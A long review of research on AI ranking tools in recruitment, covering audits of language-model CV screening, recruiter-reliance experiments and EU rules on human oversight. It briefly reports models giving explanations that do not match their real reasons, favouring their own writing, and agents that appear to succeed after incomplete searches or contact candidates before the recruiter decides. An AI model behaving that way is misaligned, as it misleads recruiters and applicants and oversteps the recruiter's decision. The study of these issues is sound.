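Surveys about trust are a poor substitute for records of how people use ranking tools. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI. But people can distrust a recommendation and still follow it. Wilson and colleagues' participants rated the AI's advice as poor but still chose the candidates it had ticked. Employers' accounts of their tools can be equally misleading, as the ICO's talks with them showed.

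Interviews are better than logs at revealing mistakes that recruiters don't know they are making, such as the twelve recruiters' wrong guesses about how the software had sorted the list. A log would show only where someone stopped reading. An employer might attribute that to laziness, when a line of text above the list explaining the order could correct the mistake.

To find out whether the four confident recruiters were right about themselves, the researchers would have needed to vary the order of candidates while those recruiters were choosing. A hiring platform could do this by asking its users whether the order affects them, then swapping neighbouring candidates in their lists for a few months. If users who say that order doesn't matter still choose a candidate more often when that candidate is placed higher, the platform will know not to rely on their answers.

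## Audits of the models that produce the rankings

Swapping candidates' places in a list shows how much recruiters rely on its order, but how much they should rely on it depends on how well a candidate's rank reflects the candidate's qualifications. Auditors can test this without recruiters. They give a ranking model CVs that differ in controlled ways, then check whether its choices change when the qualifications change and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Most recent audits test large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

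### Candidates with a known order

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*) tested models on CVs whose correct order was known. They had language models write CVs that met every requirement in real job descriptions, then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose.

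The table shows how often five of the models picked the better candidate. The last column shows how often they declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers. Some cells give a range because two different models wrote the CVs.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Equal candidates left tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
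| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

When GPT-5 failed to pick the better candidate, it declined to choose 90% of the time and picked the weaker one 10% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal candidates partly because it often declined to choose, even when one candidate was clearly better. A tool that has to fill a top-10 list can't decline to choose, so it may have to guess.

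The test is also easier than real screening. The better CV always had everything the weaker one had and more, whereas a recruiter may have to weigh one nurse's longer experience against another's specialist training. When Castleman and colleagues used real CVs from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Recruiters therefore have good reason to trust a recent model when two candidates' qualifications clearly differ, but much less reason when the candidates are ranked next to each other.

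### Agreement with human raters

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applications with those of trained students. GPT-4 rated each application from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certificates. The students had no professional screening experience, but on a sample of 60 CVs their ratings were close to those of three industry experts, with average correlations of about 0.87 to 0.95.

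GPT-4's ratings were much further from the students', with correlations of 0.57 for work experience and between 0.34 and 0.41 for the other three criteria. Some of the gap came from different standards. When a job required no certificates, the students gave candidates who had none a 3 for meeting the requirement, while GPT-4 gave them a 1. A candidate could therefore rank lower for lacking a certificate the employer never asked for. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may agree with people more closely.

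Measured agreement between recruiters and a model can also be misleadingly high. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a matching service in everyday use, where the values recruiters recorded matched the model's in 924 of 927 cases. But the recruiters had seen the model's answer before recording their own, and they gave feedback on only some candidates, so the researchers don't present the figure as accuracy. An employer who sees such a figure in a sales pitch should ask whether the recruiters gave their ratings before seeing the model's.

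### CVs that the model wrote itself

Applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and some employers use the same models to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools became common. For each CV, a model wrote a new opening summary after reading everything except the original one. The model then saw only these two summaries of the same person, in random order, and picked the stronger.

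The researchers measured bias as the share of choices in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. After they adjusted for things like length, tone and vocabulary, the bias was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The models' summaries may have been better in ways the adjustment missed, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the pairs. The three models they checked this way consistently chose their own summaries, even when people preferred the human-written ones. This check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each model.

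Models did not always favour their own summaries over those of other models. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's. Some of the bias against human summaries may therefore be a general preference for machine-written prose. The experiment couldn't settle this because no model had to choose between a human's summary and another model's.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how the bias might affect a shortlist. Each pool contained five people, each with two CVs, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluating model. The model picked four finalists from the ten CVs, so without bias each type of CV would get two places on average. The researchers report that applicants who used the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is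 a relative increase, CVs with the model's summary took about 2.5 of the four places. The paper uses the same wording elsewhere for differences in percentage points, and if that is the meaning here, they took more than three.

The paired test gave the models only the summaries. In a full CV, ten years of relevant experience would presumably matter more than the style of the opening paragraph. But style could still decide the order of applicants with similar experience.

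Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Letting each model vote with two small models reduced it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama. However, replacing the small models with two coin tosses would still halve the bias, because the main model would decide only when the coins disagreed. An employer would need to check that such a panel still picks the better candidates.

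### Applicants' names

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 audit of three models that score how similar a CV is to a job description. The researchers added 80 names to more than 550 CVs and tested whether any group appeared unusually often among the top 10% of CVs. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests for race, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests for gender, and women's in 11.1%.

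These figures are shares of tests, not candidates, so a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one. The White names were also about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, a ratio chosen to reflect the US population, so the models may have favoured common names as well as White ones.

Newer audits give different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models picked White men least often. These audits used chat models instead of similarity scores, so they don't show that the tools from 2024 have improved, and an employer has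 to test the model it uses.

### The order in which a model reads the CVs

When a model compares several CVs at once, their order can also affect its choice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on CVs with known differences in qualifications. All four picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it appeared second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half of the time when it appeared first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker CV was then more likely to win, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie. When the models saw four CVs, the strongest did best when it appeared last.

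Vohra and Ravikiran found a small effect in the opposite direction. The first of four candidates gained an average of 0.11 places, equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) also cites research by Hou and colleagues in which models were more likely to select a relevant item when it appeared near the start of a list.

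Because the direction of the order effect varies, an employer can't correct for it by always giving the last candidate a bonus. Hou and colleagues proposed running the model several times, with the candidates in a different random order each time. Without something like this, a tool that feeds in CVs by application date could keep favouring early or late applicants. The recruiter would see only the finished list, and might then favour the same people again because they are at the top.

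### Ties behind a strict order

Some order effects may be a sign that the model has no real preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which models had to choose between two options, argues that a model that always picks whichever option comes first is expressing indifference. Averaging the answers from both orders reveals the tie, but a single run looks like a firm choice. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-4 often chose a candidate with near certainty, although the researchers had tried to make the candidates equally likely to be chosen.

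Giving models the option of a tie can help. Vohra and Ravikiran's models used it whenever applications differed only in a name or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, and never when the applications differed in quality.

Even if a model does score one candidate slightly higher, a single run may not show which. Take a hypothetical model that gives Anna an average score of 74 and Ben an average of 73. Each score varies between runs along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between their scores in one run then has a standard deviation of

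√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

and the chance that Ben comes out ahead is

Φ(−1 / 4.2) ≈ 41%.

If Anna and Ben are competing for the last place on a top-10 list, Anna gets it in 59% of runs and Ben in 41%. The recruiter sees only one of them and cannot tell how close their scores were. Averaging their scores over 20 runs would put Anna ahead about 85% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 49 runs. Even then, the candidate the model scores higher may not be the one who would be better at the job.

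Scores can also vary for no apparent reason when almost nothing in the CV changes. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, a model gave the same CV 55 points with one surname and 78 with another. They chose this example because it was extreme, and they found that the kind of surname had no overall effect. But a gap that large could move someone from the top of a list to the bottom.

The same score can mean different things depending on which model produced it. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 60 would therefore usually mean "shortlist" from MiniMax-M3 and "reject" from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 also gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2. If a supplier updates its model and the employer keeps its cut-off at 70, different candidates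 may be hidden even though nobody decided to change the standard.

Broad labels avoid some of this false precision, but they can hide real differences. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The model still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no.

### Rankings in prose

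A recruiter can also get a ranking without using a hiring product. Castleman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some recruiters use general-purpose language models even without their employer's approval. Suppose a recruiter gives a chat assistant 60 CVs and asks for the best five. The reply might contain five names with a paragraph about each, but no scores and nothing about the other 55. The recruiter then wouldn't know whether the sixth candidate was far behind the fifth or nearly tied.

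The explanatory paragraphs may not give the real reasons for the ranking either. When models in Castleman and colleagues' audit chose between equal candidates, they sometimes cited "better formatting", although the CVs were formatted similarly. When Roy and colleagues asked models to check for individual qualifications, detection rates for missing requirements ranged from 26% to 87% across models. A recruiter could therefore read that a nurse has a qualification she lacks. Explanations did not help people resist wrong advice in Cecil and colleagues' hiring experiments, so the recruiter may not spot the error without opening the CV.

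The recruiter in this example has all 60 CVs and could ask for the next five names, or repeat the request with the files in a different order. These checks are harder with a recruiting agent, which Zhao and Wei define as a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools to gather information and adapts its next step to what it finds. If an agent searches the web and returns five people, the recruiter may have no record of whom it considered and rejected, or of where it didn't look. Zhao and Wei warn that an agent can appear to succeed even when its search was incomplete or its facts were out of date.

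They also distinguish agents by what the agents are allowed to do, from observing and recommending to preparing and carrying out actions. None of the 40 works they analysed establishes that such a system can safely make final employment decisions. But an agent can affect who gets a job before the final decision. If it messages the five candidates it ranks highest before the recruiter has seen the list, the recruiter can still decide whom to interview but hasn't chosen who hears about the job.

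## Interface design compared with model accuracy

An employer that wants better hiring decisions can buy a more accurate ranking model or change how recruiters see and respond to the one it has. Model audits study the first option and interface experiments study the second, usually with different tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared to show which would help more.

### What a fair comparison needs

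A fair comparison needs an experiment that varies both the model and the interface and scores every group on the same outcome. The simplest version has four groups of recruiters, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new interface. If one study counts correct decisions and another counts choices from the bottom half of a list, their improvements can't be compared.

Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment shows why a comparison has to vary both interface design and model accuracy. The AI in the experiment was right about 75% of the meals. The table's other two columns show estimated results for a less accurate and a more accurate AI, assuming people would have responded to right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment.

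| Share of right answers | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 75% | AI right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| Wait, click or own answer first | 53% | 57% | 61% |

When the suggestion appears at once, people's accuracy rises by about six points for every ten-point increase in the AI's accuracy. The interruptions raise people's accuracy by about three points with the least accurate AI and lower it by about one point with the most accurate. They stop helping when the AI's accuracy reaches about 79%. A researcher who tested only one AI could therefore find that interruptions help or harm, depending on how accurate that AI was.

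These estimates assume that people treat an AI's suggestions the same way regardless of its accuracy. People may check the suggestions less as the AI improves, so this assumption needs to be tested in an experiment.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two causes of people's mistakes that the usual measures combine. A recruiter may follow a bad recommendation because they overestimate how often the AI is right, or because they know how often it is right but still decide badly with the evidence in front of them. Telling recruiters the AI's true accuracy could help with the first problem but not the second.

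No hiring experiment found so far varies both the interface and the model's accuracy. Outside hiring, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a design that varies both. It combines six ways of keeping an operator informed with two levels of AI accuracy (correct in 100% or 60% of scenarios). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also used AIs of different accuracy (71% and 64%), but the less accurate one was also overconfident, so a difference in results between them could be due to either accuracy or overconfidence.

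Separate hiring experiments have tested model accuracy and interface design. One changed the AI's accuracy, and the other changed what the AI recommended without giving it more information.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform to screen 44 applicants each for a software engineering job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which applicants were above the required level.

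Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Everyone screened the first four applicants alone and the next eight with their assigned AI. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they were right. The results cover only the last 32 applicants, for whom they got no feedback. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

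Dell'Acqua expected a better AI to make recruiters less careful. In his mathematical model, a recruiter can check a candidate, at a cost C, to learn for certain whether they are suitable. The recruiter checks only if the AI's signal leaves the probability that the candidate is suitable between C and 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks everyone if the AI is useless and no one if it is perfect, and decisions are always right in both cases. Between these extremes, the recruiter skips some checks and makes some mistakes.

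In the model, however, a more accurate AI can nearly halve how often recruiters check candidates while barely reducing the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose half of the candidates are suitable and the effort of checking one offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision. By the model's formulas, a recruiter with a 75% accurate AI checks 60% of candidates and is right 96.0% of the time. With an 85% accurate AI, the recruiter checks 32% and is right 95.9% of the time.

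The table shows the experiment's results, calculated from Dell'Acqua's regression estimates. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The score out of 10 also accounts for how confident recruiters were.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per applicant | AI's advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
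| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did slightly better than those with the 85% accurate AI, but the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the score that includes confidence was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

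The evidence on effort is stronger, but it doesn't quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each applicant as those with no AI, while the less accurate AI made recruiters about ten seconds slower per applicant. The number of application sections they opened did not differ significantly between the two AIs. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker AI can make recruiters take longer, but not that a stronger one made them less careful than they would have been alone.

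People who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still overruled it in about 15% of cases, and nearly all of their mistakes came from overruling it. The paper's phrase "mindlessly" following the AI is therefore also a poor description of them.

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience, the 75% accurate AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% accurate AI by 1.0. Among the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points compared with 16.8), probably because they overruled it more. This pattern makes sense if experienced people rely more on their own judgement, which helps only when the AI is often wrong. But the margins of error are about as large as the differences, and the paper doesn't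 report a test of whether the two groups differed.

### What the experiment can't separate

The recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that one group read that the AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more confident about the effect on time. The description of a tool is part of its interface, so the experiment changed the interface and the model together. Separating their effects would have required two more groups, each reading the other AI's description.

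We can estimate how well recruiters told good advice from bad by combining how often they were right with how often they followed the AI. Those with the 85% accurate AI seem to have rejected about 52% of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones. For the 75% accurate AI, the estimates are 95% and 31%. The 95% is hard to believe because these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone, so the 53% in the table may understate how often they followed the advice. Still, if recruiters were better at spotting the weaker AI's mistakes, that would explain how they made up for its lower accuracy.

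Retellings have often exaggerated the findings. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying they made worse ones. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for a difference that is borderline on one measure and absent on the other. The page still cites the study as a 2022 working paper, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

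### A recommendation designed around the person

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a different kind of change in an online hiring game, where 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. The participants knew which role each applicant wanted, but only the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of the role alone, or of the personality type alone, would be right 76% of the time.

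The simplest algorithm recommended the decision most likely to be right for each personality type. A second version ignored engineers, because people could already see that they should hire every engineer, and recommended the best decision for the other applicants of each type. Two other versions were similar but gave no recommendation for some types. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version or to no algorithm.

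| Recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| Best for non-engineers of that type | 81.6% |
| First version, silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Second version, silent on some types | 80.1% |

The second version could not have been more accurate than the first by itself, because the first was already the best possible rule based on personality type alone. But people who used the second version made the right decision 5.4 percentage points more often. They also overrode its recommendations more often (26% of the time, compared with 20%), mostly because they correctly hired engineers against its recommendation. A low override rate was therefore not a sign of a good tool here.

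This is the clearest hiring evidence that the most accurate recommendations aren't always the most useful. The algorithm helped most when it was right about cases where people were unsure. Its mistakes about engineers did little harm, because people already knew the answer.

People were still far from using all the available information. With the last version, someone who combined the advice perfectly with the role would have got 24 of 25 decisions right (96%), while participants were right 80.1% of the time. They did slightly better with the simpler second version, although that difference could be due to chance.

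Understanding the algorithm probably matters too. Of the 961 people who were given an algorithm, 376 answered at least one question about it incorrectly. The benefits were larger among those who answered every question correctly, while the estimates for the rest were mostly too uncertain to show a benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess relate this to earlier work by Bansal and colleagues (2019), who concluded that people have to understand an algorithm before they can do better with it than the person or the algorithm could alone. But people who answer such questions correctly may also be more careful in general, which could explain some of the difference.

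The game made the task unusually clear. Participants saw a chart of how many good and bad applicants there were for each combination of role and personality, whereas a real employer rarely knows what its recruiters can detect that the software can't. To find out, the employer would need records of the recruiters' unassisted decisions and of how their hires turned out, but it would have no outcomes for the applicants they rejected.

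### The case for accuracy and deference

Many employers would do better to use the most accurate model available and discourage recruiters from overruling it, if the evidence on human performance holds for their vacancies. Dell'Acqua's own results support this: recruiters using the 85% accurate AI made about 256 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, compared with about 150 that the AI would have made alone. Collins concludes that these recruiters should have deferred to the AI more, and that people should have no part in simple prediction tasks like this one.

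Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found similar results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating content.

The same team has since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update that includes more work on generative AI. The table shows both sets of averages in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the combination did better.

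| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the two together usually do no better than whichever is better alone. The 2026 estimate of −0.35 comes from 171 comparisons, with a margin of error from −0.52 to −0.18, so it doesn't show that the losses from combining them have grown since 2024.

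Results vary widely around these averages. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, combinations of a person and an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss. The tasks differ too much for an average to predict what will happen with an employer's own recruiters and vacancies. Given these averages, though, an employer that keeps a person in the process to improve accuracy should be able to show that accuracy improves.

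Changes to the interface often fail to improve people's judgement. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether the points appeared one after another or all at once. Cecil and colleagues found a similar lack of benefit from explanations in hiring.

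Studies of real hiring also favour algorithms. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode an algorithm's job-test score hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected. Cowgill found that machine-learning software selected candidates from CVs better than human reviewers did. The software also raised interview rates for nontraditional candidates, which is evidence that deferring to software does not always favour people with conventional careers.

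Aka and colleagues' own experiments show that better information can help people who still make the decision themselves. An AI interviewed applicants for junior technical jobs for 30 to 40 minutes and rated their skills. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw the resulting report along with an applicant's CV. A hiring manager who didn't know which group the shortlisted candidates came from then interviewed them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

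The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to a process with or without the AI interview, and pass rates differed by 20 points. Both estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for the first ranges from about 1 to 34 points, and the range for the second includes zero. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, which makes the interviewing software.

Part of the benefit may come from checking claims that a CV can't prove. About a fifth of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill that the AI then rated at the lowest level. For 60 recorded interviews, an independent expert agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether someone had a skill.

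In the platform's past data, adding the report to the usual information improved predictions of who would pass the final interview, especially for junior candidates, whose CVs reveal least. The probability that the prediction ranked a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. Guessing would score 0.5.

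About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it, a drawback that the pass rates do not reflect. Some may have been less interested in the job, but an employer can't assume that all of them were unsuitable.

The results of these experiments are better explained by recruiters having better information than by recruiters deferring to the AI. Recruiters who read the AI's report still chose the shortlist themselves, and they picked people with weaker CV scores but stronger interview ratings than recruiters without the report did. Ranking by CV score alone would have placed some of those people lower.

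### What accuracy on one outcome leaves out

The evidence for deference depends on the outcome researchers can measure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared how long hires stayed in their jobs. Tenure matters to an employer that spends a lot on training, but someone can stay for years and be bad at the job. Aka and colleagues mainly measured whether candidates passed a final interview, and they don't know how those hired went on to perform.

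In Dell'Acqua's experiment, only maths ability counted. A recruiter who rejected a brilliant mathematician because the application suggested poor teamwork would have made a mistake by the experiment's rules, though the same decision might be right for a real vacancy. But a recruiter can always claim after a bad decision to have been looking for something else. An employer that expects its recruiters to weigh teamwork or reliability should therefore write this down in advance and later check whether their overrides led to hires who were better in those respects.

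People may also have information that the model lacks, and this is the main difference between the two hiring experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters read about the kinds of qualifications and experience that an algorithm can also process. McLaughlin and Spiess gave people information the algorithm lacked, and in three of the four groups with recommendations, people did significantly better than either a person or the algorithm could alone. Many real vacancies probably fall between these two cases. A recruiter may know that the team already has two specialists in the same area, while the software may have compared the candidate with a hundred thousand earlier applications.

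Private information is only useful if the person acts on it in the right cases. Being certain that an engineer is good is very different from having a feeling about someone after a short phone call, even though the model has neither piece of information.

The third reply is that if many employers use the same model, they all overlook the same people. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to five employers whose recruiters each wrongly reject 20% of suitable people, independently. The chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If the five employers instead share one model that wrongly rejects only 10%, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer makes fewer mistakes, but all five reject far more of the same suitable people.

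The gap is smaller in practice than in this example, because real recruiters aren't fully independent (many share the same prejudices) and employers with the same software may set different criteria. Its size depends on how similar the employers' settings are, which applicants can't see.

Sharing a model can even harm the employers themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), whose related work Donahue and colleagues mention, used similar models of noisy rankings to ask whether an algorithm or less consistent humans should rank job candidates. Suppose that, in the three-candidate example from the mathematical models, two employers hire one candidate each, one after the other. If each relies on its own recruiter, who alone would rank the best candidate first 66.5% of the time, the employers hire the best two candidates 69.3% of the time. If both use the same model, which ranks the best candidate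 first 68% of the time, they hire the best two only 68% of the time.

Two employers would do better together with separate rankings than with a shared, more accurate model. But the first employer to choose gains from the shared model, so it has no reason to give it up. Their combined loss is small, and it disappears once the shared model is right more than 69.3% of the time. The harm to people whom every employer rejects is a stronger argument against a shared model than the loss to employers.

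### When each change matters more

A short formula helps to compare the two options when a recruiter accepts or rejects a yes/no recommendation. Let m be the model's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the recruiter catches, and o the share of its correct recommendations that the recruiter overrules. Then

share of correct decisions = m × (1 − o) + (1 − m) × c.

Here, m is the model's accuracy, o is the share of its correct recommendations that the recruiter overrides, and c is the share of its mistakes that the recruiter catches. If the recruiter's habits stay the same, raising m by one percentage point raises the accuracy of final decisions by 1 − o − c points. Raising c by one point adds 1 − m points, and lowering o by one point adds m points.

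For a recruiter who accepts every recommendation, c and o are both zero, so each extra point of model accuracy becomes an extra point of correct decisions. Extra accuracy doesn't improve the decisions of a recruiter who ignores the model. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were close to this second case, as they made little use of the AI's grades. A better model would be largely wasted on users like them until the employer worked out why they weren't using it.

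Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate AI fell in between. On the rough estimates above, each extra point of AI accuracy would have gained them about a quarter of a point. An interface that halved their unnecessary overrides without affecting how many mistakes they caught would have gained them about nine points, compared with about seven for catching every one of the AI's mistakes. The paper recommends keeping recruiters attentive, but judging by its numbers, helping them recognise when the AI is right would probably have been at least as valuable.

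Relative accuracy therefore affects which interface an employer needs, as well as whether it needs a better model. A recruiter improves on the model only if

c / o > m / (1 − m).

The required ratio is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time, nearly 6 at 85% accuracy and 19 at 95%. As models improve, interfaces that merely make people disagree with the model more often become harder to justify on grounds of accuracy, unless the model's remaining mistakes are unusually serious or keep affecting the same group.

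The case for changing the interface rather than improving the model is stronger when recruiters have information the model lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's game, the algorithm could not have exceeded 76% however well it used personality types, but people reached nearly 82% with a different set of recommendations. An employer should consider changing the interface first if its recruiters talk to candidates or know the team, and if there is evidence that their overrides are usually right. If recruiters read the same CVs as the model and have no record of spotting its mistakes, the employer will probably gain more from a more accurate model, or from giving recruiters something new to read, as Aka and colleagues did.

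Judging the visible candidates better does not help people the model left off the list. To help them, the employer has to improve the ranking or show more people, and showing more people works only if someone has time to read about them.

Choosing between a better model and a better interface is hardest for passive users, who benefit most from a better model but also leave the most mistakes for a better interface to help them catch. As the three-candidate example showed, a more accurate model is an inefficient way to make up for full anchoring, but the remedies tested so far recover only part of the lost independence. An employer that cares only about correct decisions might therefore reasonably choose the better model. A better model doesn't make passive recruiters judge independently, so an employer that also wants them to decide for themselves has to change the interface or the way they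 work.

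## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

Experimenters can test whether a recruiter judges independently by changing the ranked list and seeing whether the recruiter's choices change. Courts and regulators usually review a decision after it has been made and can't rerun it, so the law relies on facts that are easier to establish, such as what the screen allowed the recruiter to do or how much weight the score had.

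Suppose a recruiter has 300 applicants for one job, ranked by software. She opens the first ten files, contacts all ten and never opens the other 290. A human clearly chose to contact the ten, but whether a human rejected the 290 is less clear and depends on which law applies.

### The EU AI Act and the design of the screen

The EU's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively.

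The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so regulators will have to decide how much is enough for a hiring tool.

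Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a hiring tool to make human oversight possible, but it doesn't require the recruiter to look beyond the top-ranked candidates. A tool could comply if every profile were one click away, the ranking were easy to override and the screen explained automation bias, even if the recruiter contacted the top ten without opening any other file. If the tool showed her only those ten and gave her no way to reach the rest, the provider would probably have a compliance problem, even if she read all ten files carefully.

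The same article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for rejecting job applicants.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias doesn't adequately address its causes, which include the tool's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can give an on-screen explanation of the bias, but the employer decides whether the recruiter has an hour or a day to review 300 applications. In the hiring experiments, a warning led people to check more but didn't improve their selections.

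The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed these duties for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written a guideline on Article 14.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies now, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text mentions online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example.

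Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, an employer can't avoid Article 22 through a token gesture such as having someone click "confirm", although a literal reading of the article would allow it. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) then had to decide whether a score could itself be the decision. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as recruitment software companies say that employers do.

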